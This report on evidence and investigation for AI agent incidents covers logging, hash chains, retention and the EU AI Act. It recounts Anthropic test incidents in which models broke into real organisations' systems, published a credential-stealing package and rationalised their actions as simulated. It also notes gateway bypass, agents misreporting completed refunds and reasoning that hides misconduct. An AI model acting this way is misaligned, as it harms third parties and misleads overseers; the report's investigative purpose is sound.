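The model had the catalogue page in its input, so it either overlooked the box size or misunderstood the quantity field. The tool definition did nothing to prevent the mistake because it gave no unit. The approval step failed separately, because the screen showed neither the price nor the unit, even though the automatic check had calculated a value of €18,000. The company should repair both the tool definition and the screen.

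When information does not exist, the record should include a note to that effect, as the entry for the random seed does. An investigator can then tell a value that was never available from one that somebody lost or deleted.

The approval also has to apply to the exact action that follows. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose agent emails documents. For one message, a separate authorisation server recorded that a named user had approved the recipient and the attachment, which it identified by a digital fingerprint. The mail gateway then recorded a delivery with the same recipient and fingerprint. For another message, the only evidence of approval was a click in the agent's own chat window, and the server held no matching permission. The click shows that someone using the account confirmed something, but not that they approved sending that file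 to that address.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and the executed action among the problems evidence systems for agents need to address. For the toner agent, the approval should cover the product, quantity, unit, price and delivery address, and the software should refuse to send an order if any of these has changed since the approval. This would not have stopped the original mistake, because the employee approved a quantity of 40. Zhao points out that even a properly recorded approval does not show what the approver understood. The closest substitute for that is a saved copy of the screen the approver saw.

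### Protecting the record

The company should record each action in two log entries with the same identifier. The first, written before anything executes, contains the proposal, the policy decision and the approval. The second contains the execution time and the receipt. If the program crashes between the two entries, responders will find a proposal without a receipt and know they have to ask the supplier what happened. If the company logged actions only after they succeeded, the log would contain nothing about the order.

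*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that works this way. A gateway, a program on a separate machine, checks each tool call the agent sends it against a policy. It logs its decision before returning it to the agent, so the record exists before the call can have any effect. The check took at most 0.03 milliseconds in the tests, so speed is a weak argument for logging afterwards. If the log is unavailable, the gateway should refuse payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. Refusing harmless searches as well may do more harm than good.

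The agent must not be able to change the log. *Hearsay* audited sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness, the software that runs the agent, wrote the record. But an agent that gains control of the machine where the harness runs may be able to rewrite the record of its own actions. The log should therefore be on another machine that the agent has no credentials for and that accepts new entries but no edits.

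A separate log is useful only if the agent's actions pass through it. When Kodathala connected two agent systems to the gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. The gateway's log would have been intact but would not have recorded the action. Companies need to disable such tools, or at least block their outside access, and then test whether the agent can still bypass the gateway another way.

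Investigators combine records from several machines, and if the clocks disagree, events can appear in the wrong order. In Zhao's email case, the authorisation server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock had been five seconds fast, the approval would have appeared to come one second after the delivery. All the machines should take their time from a common source, record it in one time zone and log any correction. Shared identifiers also let investigators match entries without relying on the clocks.

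Access to the log also needs limits. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a complete log may hold the full task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. Staff should be able to read it only for a stated purpose, and the system should record each time they do. The log should identify the credential an agent used but not contain it.

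### What a hash chain proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and it is impractical to find other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function and hₙ is the resulting fingerprint. If someone changes the quantity in entry 5 from 40 to 4, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one in the log. If they replace the logged fingerprint too, entry 6 fails to match, and so on to the end of the chain.

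Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint from entry 5 onwards, and the false chain will pass the check. To detect this, the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as an auditor or a public timestamping service. If someone later rewrites the entries it covers, the log will no longer match the outside copy. Entries made since the last copy can still be changed without detection, so an agent that makes payments needs more frequent copies than one that drafts letters.

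Even with an outside copy, a hash chain cannot show that the log is complete, because an unrecorded action leaves no gap in the chain. In Zhao's case, the agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The chain cannot show which of these happened. It also cannot show that an entry was true when it was written.

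Zhao reports an experiment from the research behind *Hearsay* in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. Checking the harness's own hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. Hash chains are not designed to detect entries that were false when the harness wrote them. To detect those, a company needs a second record, written by a gateway or the supplier's own system, for example, and has to check each record against the other. An entry that appears only in the supplier's list points to an unrecorded order, and one that appears only in the agent's log points to an order that failed or never existed.

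### Why the same inputs may not produce the same action

Investigators with a good record can read through the events in order or rerun the model on the saved inputs. Meghnagi and colleagues advise relying mainly on reading the record, because reruns are unreliable.

Re-runs differ from the original partly because models usually choose their words with some randomness, and many providers don't let customers fix the seed. Even with the temperature at zero, tiny rounding differences in the computation can change a word, and that word influences everything after it. The provider may also have retired the model version or changed a filter around it. Web pages and stock levels change too, so the record should hold a copy of the catalogue page, not just its address. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers prepare to give investigators secure access to the original model version in the original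 software environment. That removes some of these differences, but not the randomness.

A re-run provides evidence about what the model tends to do. If three of 50 re-runs produce the order for 40 boxes, the model can make this mistake from these inputs, but the result does not establish why it did so during the incident. If none do, the model may still be able to make the mistake, because a rare error may not appear in 50 tries. Investigators should connect the model to simulated tools before they begin, so that reproducing the error does not place another real order.

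### The agent's explanation is testimony

People often respond to an incident by asking the agent why it acted as it did. The model answers by generating new text from the question and whatever history it still has. It has no separate memory of how it arrived at the action. Agents produced explanations like this after deleting databases, and Anthropic later revised its interpretation of the beliefs its models had stated during test incidents.

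If responders ask the agent to explain an action, they should store its answer as testimony, in a separate file from the original record, with the exact question, the time, the model version and the material in the model's context. The wording of the question can affect the answer. For example, "Why did you ignore the box size?" assumes that the model noticed the size. Responders should ask in a copy of the session, because questions in the original would add text to the transcript and might prompt the agent to act again. An explanation can provide a lead, such as the name of a file the agent read, but responders then need to confirm it from the logs.

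Reasoning text that the model wrote before the action belongs in the original record, because it existed at the time. It calls for some caution, though, as Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that such text does not always reflect the process that produced the action, and that penalising a model for reasoning about misconduct can teach it to hide the misconduct. If the toner agent wrote "40 cartridges, so quantity 40", this is good evidence of a misreading, but the proposed call and the catalogue page are stronger evidence.

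### How long to keep it

A company has reason to keep everything, because investigators cannot know beforehand which details will matter and companies often discover incidents late. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the provider stored nothing by default. If the toner company relied on its provider's copy and queried the invoice after 45 days, the model's input would probably be gone.

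However, prompts contain personal and confidential information, storage costs money, and privacy law may require a company to delete a person's data. Each extra month of logs also increases what a thief could steal. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that a log the company is not legally allowed to keep is as useless to an investigation as one it never collected.

A sensible compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The short fields, such as the model version, the proposed call, the policy decision and the receipt, take up little space and often contain little personal data, so a company can keep them for a year or more. Full prompts and retrieved documents can expire after a default period unless someone reports an incident or near miss, in which case the company should immediately suspend deletion for the affected run and similar runs. Ezell and colleagues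 recommend longer periods from the start for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. To reduce costs, the company can store each version of the system prompt and tool definitions once and refer to it by its hash.

A program that masks names and addresses before saving a prompt may also mask the text that misled the model. It is usually better to encrypt the complete original, give the key to a few people, and redact the copies that go into reports or leave the company.

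A company can delete content from a log without breaking the log's hash chain. In Kodathala's system, the content is encrypted, and a person's request for erasure clears it but leaves the log entry in place. The chain still verifies, so an investigator can see that an action took place and that somebody later erased its content. The chain should use hashes of the encrypted text, because an outsider could work out a short item such as a phone number from a hash of the unencrypted text by trying every possibility. Erasure still destroys evidence, so a company that receives a request during an investigation needs legal advice on whether it may postpone the deletion.

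### Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a rule about preserving the system itself. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the normal deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first.

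Paragraph 6 then requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities, but need not wait for their permission, before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the text, which the July 2026 amendment left unchanged. Revoking a credential or pausing a queue does not change the model or its instructions, so it should seldom conflict with the rule. Rewriting the system prompt to see whether the fault disappears could easily do so.

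Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the date given on the *Article 73* page of an online edition of the EU AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, left that date unchanged but postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 73 has little practical effect before then because it binds only providers of high-risk systems. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also give the two later dates for the reporting duty.

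The Act generally applies to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that orders office supplies is unlikely to count as high-risk.

Before anyone changes the agent, responders should save its prompts, tool definitions, stored memory and scaffolding. This rule is worth copying into a runbook because it prevents a common mistake with almost no effort. A company that rents its model cannot save the model itself, so on the first day it should ask the provider in writing to keep that version available. Otherwise, the provider may remove it on its normal retirement schedule.

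## Four Anthropic test incidents: finding every affected run

Saved records also let a company find incidents that nobody has reported. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began a look-back search, checking past transcripts and logs for similar incidents. It found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. In August it found a fourth case, seven months old, that the search had missed.

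All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds security tests, supplied the exercises. In its prompts, Anthropic set no limits on where the models could look and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, the incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

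| Model | How it came to a real target | What it did there | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | It downloaded user records, read chat histories and deleted a user account | It lost access to the system |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that outside systems installed | It used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
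| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours, and it scanned about 9,000 others in search of the flag | It broke into one company's application, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for abandoning the task did not work | It gained administrator rights, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information | It used up the run's computing allowance |

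For Opus 4.7, the table describes the most aggressive of the four runs, which Anthropic studied in most depth.

### A package that spread

The Mythos 5 exercise included setup instructions that told new developers at the fictional company to install a package (a bundle of ready-made code) from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package with that name existed. Mythos 5 decided to publish one, with hidden code that would collect credentials from any machine that installed it, and to wait for the fictional company's systems to install it.

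It spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address for the account, and many email providers required a phone number. After failing to find a way to pay for one, it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to check them for malicious code. One company's scanner exposed its credentials during the installation. The hidden code sent them to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. Mythos 5 had not targeted this company or known that it existed. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but the model was preparing another when the session ended.

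Removing a package prevents further installations but doesn't undo the effects of code that has already run. Responders to an incident like this one also have to deal with the machines that installed the package, the credentials at the collection point, the database that those credentials opened, and the account that could publish a new version. These belong to several owners. Responders should notify the company whose credentials leaked before the others, because anyone with a copy can use them until the company replaces them. They should then check what each stolen credential gave access to, look for more credentials there, and repeat this until they find no new systems.

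Public accounts differ slightly on how long the package was available. In July, Anthropic said it was available for roughly an hour. On 9 September it said about 90 minutes, then corrected this the next day to less than an hour. Responders should take such times from the registry's own records where possible, because the times determine which downloads could have been harmful.

### One week from search to disclosure

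Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates of the response. On 23 July, staff began reviewing transcripts, saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. They identified three incidents on 24 July, and on 27 July they notified Irregular and sent notices to the affected organisations. Anthropic published its account on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected the intrusion. By 9 September it had notified everyone affected, including in the fourth case.

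Anthropic was right to stop the evaluations before it knew how many runs had gone wrong. The weekend delay between the discovery and the first notices is harder to defend. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so three more days added little to the total delay, but the owners could have used them to replace credentials. The transcripts probably already held most of the details that a first notice needs.

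The notice should also list every change the agent made. Anthropic's July account of the Opus 4.7 incident mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. The September account added that the model had modified user records and deleted an account. The owner of the database needs to know about both the leak and the changes in order to replace passwords and restore the data from a backup.

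Neither organisation had noticed anything, so Anthropic could not have relied on complaints to find these incidents. PyPI's systems detected the package, but PyPI had no obvious way of knowing that it came from an Anthropic test. A company's runbook should therefore call for a look-back search whenever another organisation discloses the kind of incident that the company's own agents could have caused. Anthropic ran such a search after OpenAI's announcement.

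### How the first search missed a case

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents decide where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed an entire set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The January run was in that set, so reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have revealed it.

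Staff discovered the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate. They searched it and found the Opus 4.6 incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* points out that the model had used the same route to the internet as in one of the cases already disclosed. Anthropic might have found the January run sooner if it had listed and searched every test that shared this route.

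Before searching, responders should work out how many runs they ought to have. The run scheduler, the invoices for computing time and the test supplier's logs can each provide a count. If the scheduler lists 150,000 runs and the search covered 141,000, someone has to find the other 9,000 before the company announces a result.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched much more widely. It gathered about 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training runs, and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four known incidents again, and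 no others of similar or greater severity.

That result depends on Anthropic's severity threshold and on which runs it included. Anthropic later extended the review to tests that were meant to have web access, staff's own use of Claude, and training with internet access. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic reported on 9 October that it had found further cases with minor effects, including one in which a model ran commands on a university's server.

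The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that few developers could carry out a search of this size. It also notes that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, which gives companies a reason not to look. A runbook can weaken that incentive by requiring a search after certain events. The search will also be far less work for most companies, because an agent that orders office supplies may have only a few thousand runs to check.

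### What a clean search proves

The filter left about 471.8 million transcripts that Claude did not review. One way to check them would be to read a random sample. Suppose that a fraction p of the unflagged transcripts contain an incident. The chance that a random sample of n transcripts contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest fraction that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

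(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n cases contains no incidents, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true incident rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Anthropic has not reported taking such a sample. If it had read 10,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing, the upper limit would be 3 in 10,000, or about 141,500 missed cases across 471.8 million transcripts. The true number may well be zero, but a sample of 10,000 is far too small to rule out a large number.

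Random sampling works badly here because the incidents are rare. Anthropic found seven affected runs among about 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. If seven more were hidden among the unflagged transcripts, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a one in 6,700 chance of including any of them. To lower the upper limit on missed cases to 100, reviewers would have to read about 14 million unflagged transcripts, more than Claude reviewed after the filter.

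The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every incident in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the effective sample is half as large and the upper limit doubles, to about 283,000 in this example.

### Targeted samples and planted cases

Responders can learn more from the same amount of reading if they concentrate on the runs most likely to have gone wrong. Anthropic's incidents all occurred in long runs of exercises from one supplier, and in three of the four incidents the model could not reach or solve its intended target. Suppose 50,000 unflagged transcripts shared these features. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of them and found no incidents, they could estimate that the group contained at most about 15 missed cases. Reading all 50,000 would remove the sampling uncertainty. The result would not apply to the other transcripts, but those are less likely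 to contain an incident.

Network logs can help define the group. It should include any test machine that sent traffic to the outside world, even if nothing in the transcript looks suspicious. Anthropic lists a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs among the measures that might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

A planted test case checks whether the search can recognise an incident. Staff take the transcript of a known incident, change the names and addresses, and mix it in with ordinary transcripts before the first filter runs. They keep a private list of the planted cases so that nobody reports one as real. The rule of three also applies here, so if staff plant 60 cases and the search finds them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of similar ones.

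Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the search is thorough. A search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Its designers also knew about those four incidents, so the search may be better at finding them than at finding unknown ones. Anthropic reported no miss rate for either stage.

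In some of the planted cases, the agent's reasoning should give an innocent explanation for its actions, because such an explanation would probably have led one of Anthropic's monitors to overlook the Mythos 5 run. Human and AI reviewers should also see a version that contains only the agent's actions and their results. Even then, planted cases can only test for the kinds of incident that somebody has thought of.

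A company that reports finding no incidents should give enough detail for readers to judge its search. In a security update of 31 August, METR (2026) wrote that it had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The wording is suitably cautious, but METR did not say how many runs it had searched or how likely the scan was to find a problem. It promised a fuller update.

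For the toner agent, a good statement might read as follows. The company searched all 12,000 runs between March and November, which matches the scheduler's count. A filter flagged 400 orders with unusual quantities or prices, and staff checked each one against the supplier's list. The filter caught 57 of 60 planted errors. Staff also checked a random 600 of the remaining 11,600 runs and found no wrong orders, so at 95% confidence no more than about 58 wrong orders remain. If 58 is too many, the company can check more runs, starting with the most expensive orders.

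### From operational failure to biased reasoning

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed between July and September. In July it judged them to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had told the models that they were offline, and the models' written reasoning often described the systems they reached as simulated. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because of a false belief, which it called arguably reasonable. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

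In September Anthropic still regarded the open connection as the immediate cause, but it now also attributed the harm to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. A first incident report should therefore describe what the model wrote and did, and present any statement about its beliefs as provisional.

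Several experiments led to the change. In one, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the results as signs of the real internet in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies were asked directly and the original was not. But the original did take a position in its reasoning for most actions, and for 72% of them it described the results as part of a simulation.

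Other experiments used resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a saved transcript, often with one detail changed. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real more often, with the share of re-runs rising from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of re-runs with or without the added signs. If the main cause had been a false belief that the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the model more cautious. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by that route, but in 22% of re-runs it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

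Resampling also weakened the most encouraging finding from July, that the internal research model had stopped after recognising a real company. When researchers re-ran the model from that point and followed it for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases, so its original decision may have been lucky. This result supports Anthropic's warning in July against drawing firm conclusions from isolated incidents.

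Opus 4.7 misjudged what it was permitted to do. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In re-runs from the incident, the model acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those runs involved only reading. A firm prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

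These differences affect which repair a company should choose. A clear statement of which systems are off limits might have been enough for Opus 4.7 but would have been less reliable for Mythos 5. In re-runs, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the limits was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A working way to give up would also have helped. When researchers added one to the internal research model's instructions, with a promise of no penalty, the model abandoned the task in every re-run within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but its command for doing so was broken.

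The experiments have limits. Each re-run starts from a transcript containing hours of the model's earlier behaviour, which can encourage the model to continue that behaviour. AI graders classified most of the outputs, and researchers could not check them all. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs that their stated beliefs were not genuine, and found only weak ones. The resampling results are more convincing because they compare the same model, judged by the same grader, with and without a change.

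Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause, but it identified one decision that it now considers a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included some exercises designed to teach the model to accept a legitimate obstacle and stop. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable. It now thinks that leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this omission is a system factor and the open connection is a contextual one. As with OpenAI's server repair in early July, closing the connection alone would not have changed the model.

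AI safety researchers largely see such incidents as failures of alignment, while security practitioners see companies neglecting basic precautions, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. The essay argues that both groups have a point. The Anthropic cases support this view because better isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and the models' behaviour determined how much harm followed once isolation had failed.

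A separate case supports the revised account of Mythos 5. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated to justify its actions. AISI also found that the model continued after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. This is more worrying than Anthropic's own result, in which an unambiguous statement usually made the model stop.

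Anthropic has also asked METR to investigate the four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR may dispute the redactions in public.

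METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied solely on the company's August report and was written under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. The count of seven affected runs and the explanation for them therefore still rest mainly on Anthropic's own investigation.

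## A constructed refund case: working out which actions really happened

Anthropic could reconstruct most of what its models did from their transcripts. But when an agent sends a request and gets no answer, the transcript doesn't show whether the action took place. The following case is fictional and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

A ticket seller cancels a concert, and its staff approve a $40 refund for each of 480 orders. An agent sends the refunds one at a time to a payment processor, the company that moves the money to customers' banks. Partway through, the processor slows down and many calls time out, so the agent retries them. That evening, the agent reports that it has issued all 480 refunds.

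### Why a timeout leaves the outcome unknown

A timeout means only that the agent's software stopped waiting for a reply. The request may have been lost on the way, in which case the customer hasn't been paid. The processor may have made the payment but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue and go through later. The agent receives the same error in each case. Stripe, a payment processor, warns in *Advanced error handling* that restoring the connection doesn't reveal whether the original request succeeded. It also treats the outcome as unknown when a request returns its general server error, code 500, because the operation may have taken effect anyway.

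An obvious precaution is to check for the payment before sending it again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) reports a test of a program that does this, using 300 simulated runs with one model and two office tasks. When failures were most frequent, agents that simply retried produced duplicates in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. Agents with the program, which also used idempotency keys, produced duplicates in 20% of runs on each task. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying worked about as well as checking and then retrying.

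Checking whether an action happened before retrying it can miss a request that is still under way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. When an action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. When the request was delayed, they created a duplicate in 56% of episodes. The check found nothing, the agent sent the request again, and both copies took effect. The simulated refund call could not create duplicates, so these figures come from other actions, such as posts, emails and software deployments.

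Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose an agent always completes a lost refund within ten minutes, which requires sending a second request in that time. If the first request is instead delayed by an hour, every check in those ten minutes gives the same result as if it were lost, so the agent still sends a second request and the customer receives $80. In general, if the agent finishes within time T and the processor's records lag behind its payments by λ, any delay longer than T + λ leads to a duplicate.

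Waiting helps if the processor guarantees a maximum delay Δ, because the agent can then check after Δ + λ. Without a guarantee, waiting is slow and unreliable. In simulations with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

It is often better for the agent to stop and report that it doesn't know. Li's agents created duplicates in about 30% of episodes when they could check an action, but in only 13% when they couldn't and usually asked a human operator instead. The simulated operator always knew the truth, which a real one may not, but the result is still a reason not to trust an empty search.

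The agent's own report can't replace a receipt. In 90% of the episodes in which an agent had created a duplicate, it reported the task as completed. The ticket seller should therefore disregard the agent's message about 480 refunds when working out who has been paid.

### How idempotency keys work and when they fail

An idempotency key is a unique label on a request. The processor stores the key with the result of the first request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the processor returns the stored result and makes no new payment, so the agent can safely retry without knowing whether the first request succeeded.

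According to Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a retry is justified in two situations. Either a key guarantees that a repeat will have no further effect, or there is authoritative evidence that the original attempt has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. Applied to one refund, their scoring gives the following number of payments:

| Agent's next step | First request was lost | First request has already gone through | First request goes through later |
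|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry with a new key sometimes produces the right result, but only by luck. A company that counts only duplicates would overlook these near misses, so it should also search its logs for unjustified retries.

Stripe's software libraries can generate a key and reuse it for their own automatic retries. But if the agent calls the refund tool again, the library may treat the call as a new operation and generate another key. Stripe therefore advises developers whose programs retry across separate calls or restarts to save the key and supply it every time. The ticket seller had not done this, so 20 customers each received two refunds.

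Models also make mistakes with keys. When Li's agents repeated a delayed request with the original key, none of 432 repeats caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both caused duplicates. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna was given a valid key and an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", the model used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions and the invalid one in 11. It used the valid key in 39 of 40 when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string". Two other OpenAI models always used the valid key. The tests covered only four software tasks with one decision each, but they are a good reason not to let the model choose the key.

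Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its API, and reusing a key after Stripe deletes it creates a new request (Stripe, *Idempotent requests*). The payment processor Checkout.com, which accepts keys for refunds, also keeps them for 24 hours by default (Checkout.com, *Idempotency*, 2025). The billing service Chargebee keeps them for only 30 minutes (Chargebee, *Idempotent requests*). An agent that resumes a paused queue on Monday could therefore repeat Friday's refunds even if it uses the original keys.

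If the agent changes an argument, such as the amount, but keeps the same idempotency key, Stripe returns an error. This prevents a duplicate, but the agent may react by generating a new key. Stripe advises checking that the original operation neither succeeded nor is still running before generating one.

A key also does nothing if the receiving service ignores it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated business tasks in which a reply went missing after the action took effect. Only three of the services recognised keys. With two commercial models, agents that sent keys recovered correctly in 33% of the trials they could complete without a fault. The rate rose to 97% when the researchers made every service honour keys.

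The ticket seller's software should create one key for each approval before the first attempt and attach it to every attempt. The approval number is a good basis for the key. Sah and colleagues calculated keys from the task and the arguments, so two genuine $40 refunds to one customer in the same task could be mistaken for a repeat. Mansoor and colleagues included the agent's identity and a time period, so a retry in the next period, or by a replacement agent, could get a new key.

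### Totals that look nearly right

The processor's records show 483 settled payments, worth $19,320. The company approved 480 refunds, worth $19,200. The difference is $120, or about 0.6%. Staff soon find three payments that match no approval and seem to explain the whole difference. If they recovered those three payments and stopped there, the totals would agree.

The individual records tell a different story:

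| Result | Approved refunds | Settled payments | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid once | 440 | 440 | Correct |
| Paid twice | 20 | 40 | $800 overpaid |
| Not paid | 15 | 0 | $600 still owed |
| Pending | 5 | 0 | $200 undecided |
| No matching approval | 0 | 3 | $120 overpaid |
| Total | 480 | 483 | $920 overpaid, $600 owed, $200 undecided |

The 20 extra payments happen to cancel out the 15 missing and five pending ones. Comparing totals can reveal a problem, but matching totals don't show that each customer received the right amount.

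### The reconciliation algorithm

Responders can find these differences with a procedure that doesn't depend on the agent's account of events:

1. Freeze all retries.
2. Export the company's ledger of approvals and the processor's ledger of payments.
3. Match entries by idempotency key.
4. Match what is left by amount, customer and time.
5. Classify each approval and each payment.
6. Hold every item whose outcome is unknown.
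7. Correct the rest with a person's approval, using a new key for each new payment.
8. Export and compare again, and repeat until no difference is unexplained.

The freeze has to cover the software around the agent as well as the agent itself. In Li's simulations, every action happened exactly once in 72% of episodes without automatic retries by that software, but in only 50% with them.

The exports should start before the first approval and run past the last retry, with all times in one time zone. The company's export should include the key of every attempt, even those that ended in an error. Stripe also recommends storing the company's own identifier in a payment's metadata, a field where the company can keep its own notes. If the ticket seller had put the approval number there, responders could match a payment to its approval even after a retry had changed the key.

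Matching by key is reliable where both sides have the key. The fallback is weaker, particularly here, because every refund is for $40 and can be distinguished only by customer and time. A customer who bought two tickets in separate orders may correctly have two refunds a few seconds apart, and staff could mistake one for a duplicate and ask for it back. Staff should check every match that relies on the fallback.

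The matching program also has to be able to match several payments to one approval. If it pairs each approval with the first payment it finds and then removes both from the list, it will report 23 payments without an approval instead of three.

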